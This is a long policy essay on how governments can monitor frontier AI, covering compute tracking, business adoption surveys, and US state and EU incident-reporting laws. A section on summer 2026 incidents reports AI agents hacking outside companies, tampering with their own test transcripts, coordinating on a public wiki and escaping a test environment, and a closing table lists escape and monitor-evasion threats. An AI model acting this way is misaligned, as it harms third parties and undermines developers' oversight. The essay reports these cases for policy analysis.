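The method also works abroad. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page includes a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. But as of December 3, 2026, the database covered only about 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a possible range of 30% to 79%. Sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find, and some of Amazon's buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside.

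Outsiders can learn all this without any AI law, but they rely heavily on other laws. Companies file for air-quality permits because diesel generators pollute, and they publish S-1 filings because investors need protection. A government that relaxed those rules to speed up construction would also lose information about AI. It could replace some of that information by analyzing satellite images itself or buying the analysis. The research firm SemiAnalysis already sells companies a data center model based partly on such images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

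### Working out what a cluster is for

Epoch AI reports that in May 2026 Anthropic signed an agreement to use all of the computing power at Colossus 1, SpaceX's older site. A satellite could not have shown that a different frontier developer was now using the site, because the chips and cooling equipment stayed where they were. The three users of Colossus 2 are Anthropic, SpaceX's AI division and the coding company Cursor. Outsiders know this because the companies disclosed it, but many other such arrangements are secret.

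Leicht has a more fundamental objection to using computing power as an early warning. The best chips are good at almost every kind of AI work, and their owners can divide up a cluster and rent out the parts, so knowing where the chips are reveals little about what developers will do with them. Leicht argues that nobody could have foreseen the shift to reasoning models from public information about computing power, because developers could make it with chips they already had.

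A rough calculation supports Leicht's point. The chips at Colossus 2 can perform about 2.2 × 10²¹ operations a second at their peak. If a developer used the whole site at 40% of that speed, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in New York's RAISE Act, would take

10²⁶ / (0.4 × 2.2 × 10²¹) ≈ 114,000 seconds,

or about 32 hours. The run could start and finish between two satellite images. The site would look the same if it had spent those hours answering customers' questions.

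National and global totals of computing power are no better as a guide to frontier AI. Leading developers don't use most of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Much of the rest probably goes to smaller language-model companies, open-weight models, and systems for uses such as images, biology and recommendations.

The number of chips a company or country has limits what it can do. If a country has chips for only one very large training run, its rivals don't need to plan for five. To learn more than this limit, a government would need to know who controls the chips, how much of their time goes to training, experiments and customers, and whether what it has been told is true.

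Cloud companies can help governments find out who controls computing power, because they know who is paying for the chips, how many they rent and for how long. President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, called for American cloud companies to report large jobs that foreign customers ran in their data centers. Such reports could reveal a developer that officials had never heard of. They are less useful for tracking companies that own their chips, and a customer that wanted to avoid notice could spread its orders across several providers.

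For the largest data centers, Belfield suggests regular, anonymized usage reports to auditors and eventually inspections. Auditors could also send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to solve it in time might be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor would learn only whether the chip was in use, which protects trade secrets and could make the method attractive for verifying a treaty. But the test would not have revealed the shift to reasoning models either, since it can't show what a busy chip is working on.

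Only developers have good records of how they divide their computing power, and they have been reluctant to share them. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose how much compute it had used for training, citing competition and safety. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) recommended that the British government collect data on broad trends in compute use and ask leading laboratories to notify it when they began large training runs.

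A regular breakdown of computing power by purpose might have revealed the shift to reasoning models, though notice of a training run alone would not have. Officials could have seen computing power move from pre-training to post-training and inference, even if they didn't know why. A company's internal figures can also show changes that satellites can't detect. For example, Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month.

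### How many businesses use AI?

The US government surveys businesses about AI deployment unusually often. Every two weeks, the Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 200,000 of the 1.2 million businesses in its sample, so each business gets it every twelve weeks. The bureau asks whether the business used AI in the last two weeks. The share that said yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied.

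A change in the question has made longer comparisons difficult. Until November 2025, the bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services". It then asked about AI used in "any of its business functions", which also covers work like marketing and accounting. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison calculates that about 12% of the largest firms said yes to the old question in September 2025, and about 30% said yes to the new one by February 2026. Nobody can tell how much of that increase came from greater AI use and how much from the new wording. Under the new wording, the figure had reached about 40% by October 2026.

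That month the bureau changed the question again to comply with an executive order. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The overall share fell to 24.2% in the first survey with the new wording and reached 25.0% in the second, so the change seems to have had little effect on the results. It still shows how easily politics can interfere with a series that is valuable mainly because it measures the same thing each time.

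Other measures produce very different results. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares surveys of firms and individuals. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, shows how much the result depends on whether large firms count for more than small ones. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses payment data from the corporate-card company Ramp, whose customers may not be typical.

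| What the figure measures | Share | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI in any business function | 18% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| The same firms, weighted by number of employees | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| Individuals who use generative AI for work | About 41% | November 2025 |
| Businesses that pay for an AI product or service | More than half | September 2026 |

These figures don't necessarily conflict. The first row counts a shop with three employees and a bank with 100,000 as one firm each, and some people use AI at work without telling their employer. But a politician can find an official-looking figure to support either the claim that AI use is widespread or the claim that it is rare.

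The survey also asks businesses whether they expect to use AI in the next six months, which gives officials some advance notice. In 2023 businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14%. Their expectations were more accurate by late 2025, when just over 20% expected to use AI within six months and just over 21% did, according to TechInformed's summary of a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis.

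Answers to the main question show how widely AI has spread, but not how much businesses depend on it. A company that uses a chatbot to polish emails would give the same answer as one that lets agents run its warehouse.

### What developers' usage records can add

Developers and the companies that host their models have much more detailed records. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) lists figures that governments could request, such as how much each industry uses a model, what people use it for, and how often it uses tools like a web browser. An increase in tool use could be an early sign that people are letting AI act more independently.

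Anthropic publishes some data of this kind in its Economic Index. The first study, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), used an automated, privacy-preserving system to match millions of conversations with Claude to a US government list of the tasks in each occupation. Software development and writing together accounted for nearly half of use. In about 36% of occupations, people used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks. In 43% of conversations, people appeared to hand Claude a task to complete, while in the other 57% they worked with it or learned from it.

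No business survey could produce figures this detailed. But they cover only Anthropic's users, and a conversation that resembles a lawyer's task may come from a student. The records also end when the user closes the chat, so they don't show whether anyone acted on the answer. Anthropic decides what to measure and when to publish the results.

A statistics office could collect comparable data from every large developer. Stein and colleagues point out that Britain's Office for National Statistics already receives aggregated data from payment companies, and that a 2017 law lets it compel businesses to answer surveys. The same approach could show how AI use varies by industry without giving officials anyone's conversations.

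### Jobs and harms

Labor statistics track employment and wages, which many voters care about most, but they rarely show why those figures changed. If a country loses customer-service jobs, the cause could be AI, a recession or a move to cheaper countries. Officials would have better evidence if they could combine job figures with AI usage data and check whether employment fell most in the industries and regions that adopted AI fastest. Even then, the evidence would come only after workers had been harmed.

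Databases of AI harms also record damage after it happens. Because they depend on public sources such as news reports, they show what kinds of things go wrong but give poor estimates of how often.

Pollsters can avoid some of this bias by asking a sample of the public. In June and September 2026, Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos asked American adults whether they had experienced cyber incidents. Epoch AI detected no increase since the launch of Claude Fable 5, despite widespread worry that such models could help hackers. This is mildly reassuring about everyday crime, but it provides little evidence about rare, severe attacks. A poll of individuals could easily miss a break-in at a power company.

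Leicht thinks governments can rely on such late indicators only if AI's effects grow gradually. A new training method could change what models can do almost overnight, or a small improvement could make a system useful for a dangerous task after months of falling just short. In either case, the statistics would show little change until it was too late to prepare.

### Privacy, trade secrets and open-weight models

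Usage data arrive sooner, but collecting them raises privacy and commercial concerns. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers without expecting a government to read the conversations. Analysts can instead use totals or conversations that users donate, though donors may not be typical users. Companies worry that figures on use by industry would show competitors where to find customers. Confidential reporting eases that worry, but Stein and colleagues warn that conflicts between commercial interests and public safety have emerged in other industries where governments promised full confidentiality.

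Open-weight models leave a bigger gap because nobody has complete records to share. Once a company has downloaded the weights, it can run the model on its own or rented computers, and the developer receives no usage data. A government can at least ask a cloud company that hosts the model, but it has no practical way to collect usage data from thousands of businesses and individuals running it on their own hardware.

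This gap now affects ordinary American companies. In a November 2026 report, the Republican chairs of two House committees warned that startups and large firms were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs called for barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and said that removing them later would take years. To enforce such a ban, officials would have to find out where the models are running. The Census Bureau's main question wouldn't help, because it doesn't cover which model a business uses.

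Open-weight models are also too close behind closed models for governments to ignore. Epoch AI estimates that the best one trails by six to seven months on cyber tasks, close to the British institute's estimate of four to seven. Usage reports from the leading American developers could therefore look reassuring while people with bad intentions used open-weight models that were nearly as good.

### Early signals and late ones

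Large AI data centers can go from empty land to operation in under two years, so watching construction often gives a government a year or more of warning. Chip sales give less notice. Epoch AI assumes chips are in use about one quarter after they are sold. The other sources mostly become useful once someone is training or using a model.

| Signal | When it arrives | How hard it is to hide |
|---|---|---|
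| Data center construction | Often a year or more before the site opens | Very hard for one large site; easier for many small ones |
| Chip sales | Around the time the chips start work | Hard for a listed company; smugglers can hide the destination |
| Cloud customer records | When a customer rents the chips, if the provider has to report it | Fairly hard with one provider; easier if the customer splits its orders |
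| Developers' reports on how they use computing power | During training, if a law requires them | Easy unless someone audits the company |
| Usage data | Within days of release | Easy for a company to withhold; often nonexistent for open-weight models |
| Business surveys | Weeks after businesses start using AI | Most businesses have little reason to lie, but may not know what their staff use |
| Employment and harm data | Months or years after the effects begin | Hard to hide large effects; easy to blame them on something else |

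Data centers and chips are the earliest signals and the hardest to hide, but they reveal the least about what a model will do. Private groups already count them fairly well, and the Census Bureau already surveys businesses. A new reporting law would therefore add the most if it covered who is using the largest clusters and for what, which only developers and cloud companies know.

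## What do the transparency and reporting laws require, and what have they revealed?

American states' frontier AI laws mostly require developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks and to tell the state when something goes badly wrong. They don't require developers to say who is using the largest clusters or for what. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) came first. New York and Illinois followed with laws that copy much of its text, and the European Union has a code with similar but stricter requirements.

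### The reasoning behind "trust but verify"

The American laws draw heavily on the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, published in June 2025. In it, Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any bill but argued for a type of law they called "trust but verify".

The report's argument starts from the fact that developers know far more about their models than anyone else, and that the industry has no settled norms about what to publish. A state can use this expertise by requiring companies to describe their own safety practices, but it then needs ways to check what they say. The report therefore recommends outside evaluations, legal protection for whistleblowers, and a system for reporting harm after a model is in use. Its examples from consumer products and energy are meant to show that regulators can rely on an industry's knowledge only if someone independent checks its claims.

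Bommasani and colleagues also expected incident reports to show which problems existing agencies could handle. For instance, agencies might be able to address AI-assisted fraud without a new AI law.

They did not think governments should wait for disasters before acting. They counted modeling, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, and warned that early policy choices can shape a technology for a long time. That warning applies to reporting laws too. If a state starts by requiring the wrong information, companies will build their procedures around that requirement, and other states may copy it.

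### Four sets of rules compared

The table draws on the texts of two laws, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). For Illinois, it uses a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The last column covers the safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* and the parts of the AI Act that back it up.

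| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start date** | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Legal duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same | Companies that sign, for models with "systemic risk" |
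| **What they publish** | A safety framework and a report on each new model | Same, with more detail in the framework | Same, with machine-readable summaries | Summaries, where these help to reduce risk |
| **What they report in confidence** | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Same | Same | The full framework, and a report on each model before release |
| **Incident deadline** | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same as New York | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious security breaches, up to 15 for other harms |
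| **Audits** | None required | None required | Every year, by an independent auditor | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions |
| **Whistleblowers** | Protects staff who work on critical safety risks | No provision | Similar to California | Companies promise not to retaliate |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

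A company that doesn't sign the Code of Practice must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

New York's law is close to California's, but some of its wording is stronger. California requires a company's framework to describe how the company "approaches" various risks, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" them. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes this change and the shorter deadline for reporting incidents as wins for legislators in a negotiation where they gave up a lot.

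When a reporting deadline starts may matter more than how long it is. California's 15 days start when a company "discovers" an incident, but the law doesn't define the word. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises company lawyers to define it themselves. New York's 72 hours start once the company knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened. A developer that spends three weeks investigating a suspicious event could still be on time in California but would probably be late in New York.

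New York also gives its regulatory office more control. A California developer can replace the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries with another "reasonable" one by telling the state, whereas in New York the office has to agree. Large developers share the office's running costs, which should make it less dependent on the state budget. They also have to disclose who owns them. Operating without a current disclosure statement can cost $1,000 a day, which is trivial for these companies.

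The main penalties are small too. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum of $1 million is 0.01% of that revenue. The EU's maximum for the same company is $300 million. California's and New York's civil penalties apply only to large developers. A company that trains a frontier model but earns less than $500 million has to report incidents, but neither law sets a fine for failing to do so.

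### How much detail a transparency law contains

SB 53 is itself a detailed plan, although supporters of monitoring often present transparency laws as the alternative to such plans. It fixes in advance who must do what, at which thresholds and in which order. It lists ten topics that a framework must cover. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A company that redacts a published document must describe what it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. A large developer must send monthly updates to any employee who reports a danger through its anonymous channel.

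This detail can go wrong in the same ways as the detail in any other law. If spies copied a frontier model's weights and nobody had been hurt yet, the company might not have to report the theft, because the law counts unauthorized access to weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". New York and Illinois use the same definition. The EU's code, by contrast, gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

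California's whistleblower section has its own, slightly broader definition, which also covers stolen weights that lead to property damage. The difference may be a drafting accident. The state would probably want to hear about such a theft while it could still help limit the damage, but the reporting duty doesn't require that.

Even with a narrower law, legislators had to predict which events would be worth reporting. They seem to have pictured an accident with casualties, but the events of summer 2026 looked quite different.

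### The missing half of "trust but verify"

SB 53 relies heavily on trust. In July 2025 the bill still required annual third-party audits, a requirement that came from the working group behind the California Report, according to a California Assembly analysis. The legislature removed the audit requirement before passing the bill. New York's bill also started with an audit requirement and lost it after fierce opposition, CSIS found. In place of audits, both laws only require a company to disclose how much it used outside evaluators, and a company can comply by disclosing that it used none.

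Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to check compliance and will have to depend on news reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. It quotes Newsom as saying that the law he signed "does a little, not enough."

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the law more favorably, as empowering government bodies to verify what companies claim. The law's text supports the critics' account more. It makes false statements illegal and requires officials to review incident reports, but it doesn't give them a right to inspect a company or order a test. The attorney general can sue over a false statement, but only if someone first notices that it is false.

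Illinois restored the audit requirement, and from 2028 a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. This is an improvement, but the auditor checks whether the company followed the law's framework requirements, and the company writes the framework, so a developer with a weak framework could follow it and get a clean audit.

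Whistleblowers are another check on companies. SB 53 forbids a developer from punishing a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If the employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed them anyway.

Few people qualify for the whistleblower protections in California's AI law. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. An engineer who trains models and happens to find evidence of a cover-up would probably not be covered. California's general whistleblower law still protects that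 engineer for reporting a violation of the law, but a model can be dangerous even if no one has broken a law. The New York act has no whistleblower section.

### The federal bills

Congress has considered replacing these state laws with a national one. Soon after the June 2 executive order on AI security, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It copies the states' requirements for frameworks, model reports and incident reports, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but goes much further on audits. Large developers would have to hire a federally licensed auditor within a year of enactment and every six months after that. The auditor would assess whether the company complies with the law and whether its safety measures are adequate. Federal officials could order extra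 audits, for instance after an incident.

The draft is stricter than the state laws in that it would require companies to report incidents even if no one has been harmed. But it leaves out incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, which the state laws cover. It would also give companies 15 days to report, as California does, while New York and Illinois have chosen 72 hours.

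Penalties under the draft could reach $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks this may be more lenient than the state laws, because a state could perhaps find several violations in one day. But the draft looks harsher on a single long violation. A report filed 30 days late could cost up to $30 million, while California might treat it as one violation with a maximum penalty of $1 million.

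The same sponsors and four colleagues introduced the frontier AI part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, 2026. A sponsor quoted in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) said the bill ties coverage to how much a company spends on AI research and development. Audits would be yearly, half as often as in the draft. Another sponsor called the bill imperfect and only a first step.

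Neither proposal has become law. In mid-November, California was still describing federal oversight as a gap that states needed to fill.

Either proposal could also weaken the state laws. The draft would block states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models, and the FRONTIER Act aims for a uniform national standard on transparency, audits and reporting. Companies would then have one set of rules to follow, which is a reasonable goal. But if a federal law kept the draft's 15-day deadline and overrode the state deadlines, officials in New York and Illinois could lose their 72-hour reports soon after they began receiving them.

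### What SB 53 has produced so far

Before SB 53 took effect, companies differed widely in what they said about incidents. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind. The company had said only that it would "aim to share" information with governments if a model posed a serious unaddressed risk to public safety. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers with models above the threshold to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. The attorney general can sue them if they don't follow what they published.

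Much of the rest is confidential. The state's emergency office, Cal OES, had no official reporting system at first and only gave companies contact details. It now runs a portal, described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, where developers and the public can report incidents. Developers also submit their summaries of risks from internal use there. None of these reports is available under California's public records law.

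The office's first incident report isn't due until January 2027. It will give the legislature and the governor anonymized, combined figures. Until then, outsiders can't tell how many incidents, if any, developers have reported. The attorney general will produce a similar summary of whistleblower reports. New York's first incident report is due a year after this office's, and Illinois's a year after that, about two and a half years after Illinois's governor signed the law. Annual statistics are a slow way to learn about models that developers replace every few months.

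The Carnegie paper is sympathetic to SB 53, which makes its list of remaining work more telling. It says California still needs to make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, one of the law's main goals. It also calls for more capacity to evaluate models and a response to AI systems that automate AI research.

One author has since joined Cal OES, which receives the reports. Another, who co-led the California Report, now works at Anthropic, and one of the group's advisers has joined OpenAI. Few people can do this work, so the state and the companies it supervises are hiring from the same small group.

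On November 18, 2026, less than fourteen months after Newsom signed SB 53, California published recommendations for further laws. They include safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers, and ways for the state to respond to emergencies, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026).

Supporters of monitoring hope for this sequence, in which disclosure comes first and stricter rules follow once there is evidence. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But it is too early to credit SB 53's reports for the new proposals, because the reports are secret and that summer's news gave people other reasons to want stricter rules.

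### The containment failures of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. Two more incidents involving OpenAI became public later. These incidents are a useful test of the reporting laws because officials would want to hear about events like them.

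| Incident | How the public found out | What the European Commission received |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI disclosed it in July | A briefing from OpenAI before the disclosure |
| Attacks on three companies | Anthropic disclosed them on July 30 | A briefing from Anthropic before the disclosure |
| Agents using DseWiki, a German site for developers, from May 11 to July 2 | Four outside researchers published an investigation | An incident report from OpenAI, on a date the Commission would not give |
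| RubyGems, in May | It came to light only later | No formal report as of September |

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about the incidents before the public knew, an official said, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The AI Act's reporting duty already applied, although the Commission's power to impose fines was still days away. It is hard to say whether the companies were obeying the law, preparing for enforcement or being sensible before bad news came out.

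The other two incidents are less encouraging. On DseWiki, the researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). The agents had been using the site as their own noticeboard for more than seven weeks. Outsiders could piece this together without any reporting law because the website was public, but they could not have done so if the agents had stayed on a private network.

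OpenAI had filed no formal report about the RubyGems incident when the Commission answered Euractiv's questions in September, but the EU's AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be before a company must report it. OpenAI may therefore have had a defensible reason for not filing. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act, but that similar incidents in the future may not be.

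California's law is even less clear about these events. None of them seems to have killed or injured anyone or caused $1 billion in damage, so three of the four kinds of critical safety incident don't apply. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behavior. The agents in the Hugging Face case tried to tamper with their own transcripts during a test of hacking skill, which arguably fits. But the deception must also show "materially increased catastrophic risk". A cautious company would report such an event, but a company that preferred not to could argue that the law doesn't require it. The reports are secret, so the public can't find out whether OpenAI filed one.

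The incidents affected policy mainly through the companies' public announcements. When the FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it on July 23, one of them argued for it by citing a model that had escaped its developer's test environment that same week. The incident wasn't the reason they wrote the bill, because they had been working on it since the earlier draft.

The Commission then used its legal power to demand information, and by September 1 it had sent formal requests to more than 30 AI providers. In mid-October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the incidents as the first enforcement test of the Act. SB 53 gives Cal OES no comparable power to demand answers from a whole industry. Cal OES can review what companies submit and pass it on to other parts of government.

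### When disclosure changes what companies do

Other industries have had disclosure laws for decades, and researchers have measured some of the effects. The best-known example is the US Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986 after a chemical leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Each year, factories have to report how much of each listed chemical they released, and the government publishes the figures for each site. The law doesn't limit the releases.

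The first figures came out in 1989. James Hamilton found in *Pollution as News* (1995) that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day of publication. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found in *Information as Regulation* (1997) that the companies whose shares had fallen most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries did. This is good evidence that publishing figures can change what companies do, at least when the figures surprise investors.

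Some of the reported improvement may not have happened. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the companies' reports with readings from government air monitors. Large reported drops in emissions did not always show up in the readings. The researchers could discover this only because the government was measuring the same chemicals.

Drinking water provides a clearer test of disclosure. From 1998, American water suppliers had to produce annual reports on contamination, and the larger ones had to mail them to customers. In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008), Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead found that Massachusetts suppliers that had to mail the reports reduced their violations by 30% to 44%. Giving the information directly to people who would be upset by it seems to have made a large difference, even though few customers can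 switch to another water company.

Aviation uses confidential reports for a different purpose. In 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after the same misunderstanding about an approach to the airport. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew.

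The government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System two years later. Pilots send their reports to NASA instead of the aviation regulator, NASA removes their names, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days. NASA then warns the rest of the industry about hazards. Pilots and others have filed more than two million reports. The system collects information that people would otherwise have kept to themselves, but its effect on crashes is hard to measure because aircraft, radar and training improved over the same period.

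SB 53 combines parts of both approaches but leaves out important parts of each. The public documents it requires contain few figures that an investor or customer could compare across companies. A model report has to list the supported languages and the release date, but disclosing these won't improve anyone's behavior. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, which is more useful, but each company chooses its own tests and thresholds, so there is no common measure like pounds of benzene per year.

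Its confidential reports lack the features that make the aviation system work. A company that reports an incident gets no protection from penalties. Officials may pass a report on to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the law doesn't require anyone to warn other developers. If one company discovers that its agents can escape a common type of test environment, its rivals might learn this from the news. TWA's pilots were in a similar position, because they could have learned about the mountain only from another airline. New York's office could do better, because that state's law lets it consider rules on sharing information after an incident.

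A single report can't easily both put pressure on a company and help other developers learn from its incidents. Publishing the company's name next to its incidents creates that pressure, but it also gives the company a reason to report fewer of them and could make the most honest developer look the most dangerous. A sensible division would be to publish what outsiders can measure or audit, such as scores on a standard set of tests, and to keep early incident reports confidential while quickly sending the lessons to every developer.

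## Why write detailed plans before the evidence is in?

California and New York have chosen to collect information first, and the public won't see even combined incident figures until 2027. That approach works only if the evidence is reasonably complete and governments can still act once they have it, and critics doubt both. Some also think that writing out a plan is the best way to find its faults, and that politicians need a plan to campaign on. The fullest plan so far is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario from July 2026 in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development.

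### Who controls the evidence?

Requiring a high standard of proof before making policy favors whoever holds the data. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, give the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant from February 2023 that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Outside researchers could have learned from such a report, but the company had little commercial reason to write one.

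Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to insult a demographic group, but the model may still make subtler prejudiced associations. There is no data on a disaster that has never happened. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think this record made engineers more likely to neglect warnings.

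Casper and colleagues also compare AI with tobacco and fossil fuels. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 Fred Singer, a critic of climate policy, wrote that the science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. They print these statements next to a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing SB 1047, and invite readers to guess which is which. They also quote S. J. Green, who helped run British American Tobacco's campaign of denial and later broke with the company: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

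The comparison is weaker than it looks because the tobacco industry was disputing evidence that already existed. The US Surgeon General had concluded by 1965 that smoking causes lung cancer. For the worst AI risks, much of the evidence doesn't exist yet, and people can ask for it in good faith. The comparison also draws only on cases where delay turned out badly. A fair test would include technologies that people feared and that proved harmless.

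Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, while a required nutrition label is process regulation. Casper and colleagues don't conclude that governments should legislate against every imaginable risk. Limited knowledge is a reason to require the label sooner, even though it can be a good reason to postpone a ban.

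"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 goals for process regulation, all meant to produce evidence. Developers would register frontier models, disclose where their computing clusters are, commission independent risk assessments and report incidents. By the paper's assessment, the EU fully met nine of the goals as of February 2025. The United States and Britain each fully met one, because they had set up a government AI institute. California has since covered several more through SB 53.

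Errors in a compute threshold do less harm in rules like these. If the threshold covers a company it shouldn't, that company fills in some unnecessary forms. Leaving out a company that should be covered is worse, because officials may never learn what they missed.

One of the 15 goals has more force than current reporting laws. Courts could compare a developer's safety documents with its competitors'. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers, because the documents may come up in a lawsuit. If the law requires the documents anyway, failing to write down dangers is also a legal risk.

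These arguments strongly support requiring disclosure without waiting for proof, but they barely support writing detailed plans, because the first step they justify is better monitoring.

### What governments could lose while they watch

*The Closing Window*, which Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in August 2026, examines whether governments that later decide to restrain AI will still be able to. It outlines a hypothetical international agreement that bans training runs above a compute threshold. Countries would move large clusters into monitored data centers, track new chips, restrict research that undermines the threshold, and check on one another. Barnett describes fifteen developments that would make such an agreement harder or impossible, and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

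| Development | What goes wrong | Can governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Existing chips scatter | Smuggling and stockpiling leave too many chips untracked | With difficulty |
| Chip production spreads | New chips come from too many factories to follow | With difficulty |
| Owners fool the monitors | Countries stop trusting reports on what chips are doing | Yes |
| Distributed training improves | Developers train one model across many small clusters | With difficulty |
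| Algorithms improve | Dangerous models need less computing power | Almost impossible |
| New methods or longer reasoning | A limit on training compute stops limiting capability | Almost impossible |
| Research limits fail | Researchers move abroad or work in secret | With difficulty |
| Someone trains a dangerous model | Nobody can prove that every copy is gone | Almost impossible |
| Someone releases or steals it | People can run it on small clusters | Almost impossible |
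| An autonomous model gets out | It copies itself and finds its own computing power | Almost impossible |
| Society comes to depend on AI | Restraint costs more and loses public support | With difficulty |
| AI companies gain influence | They lobby against restraint | Yes |
| Countries refuse inspections | Rivals can't trust one another to comply | Yes |
| Nobody will enforce the rules | Cheating has no consequences | Yes |
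| World politics changes | More countries lead in AI, or the US and China fight | With difficulty |

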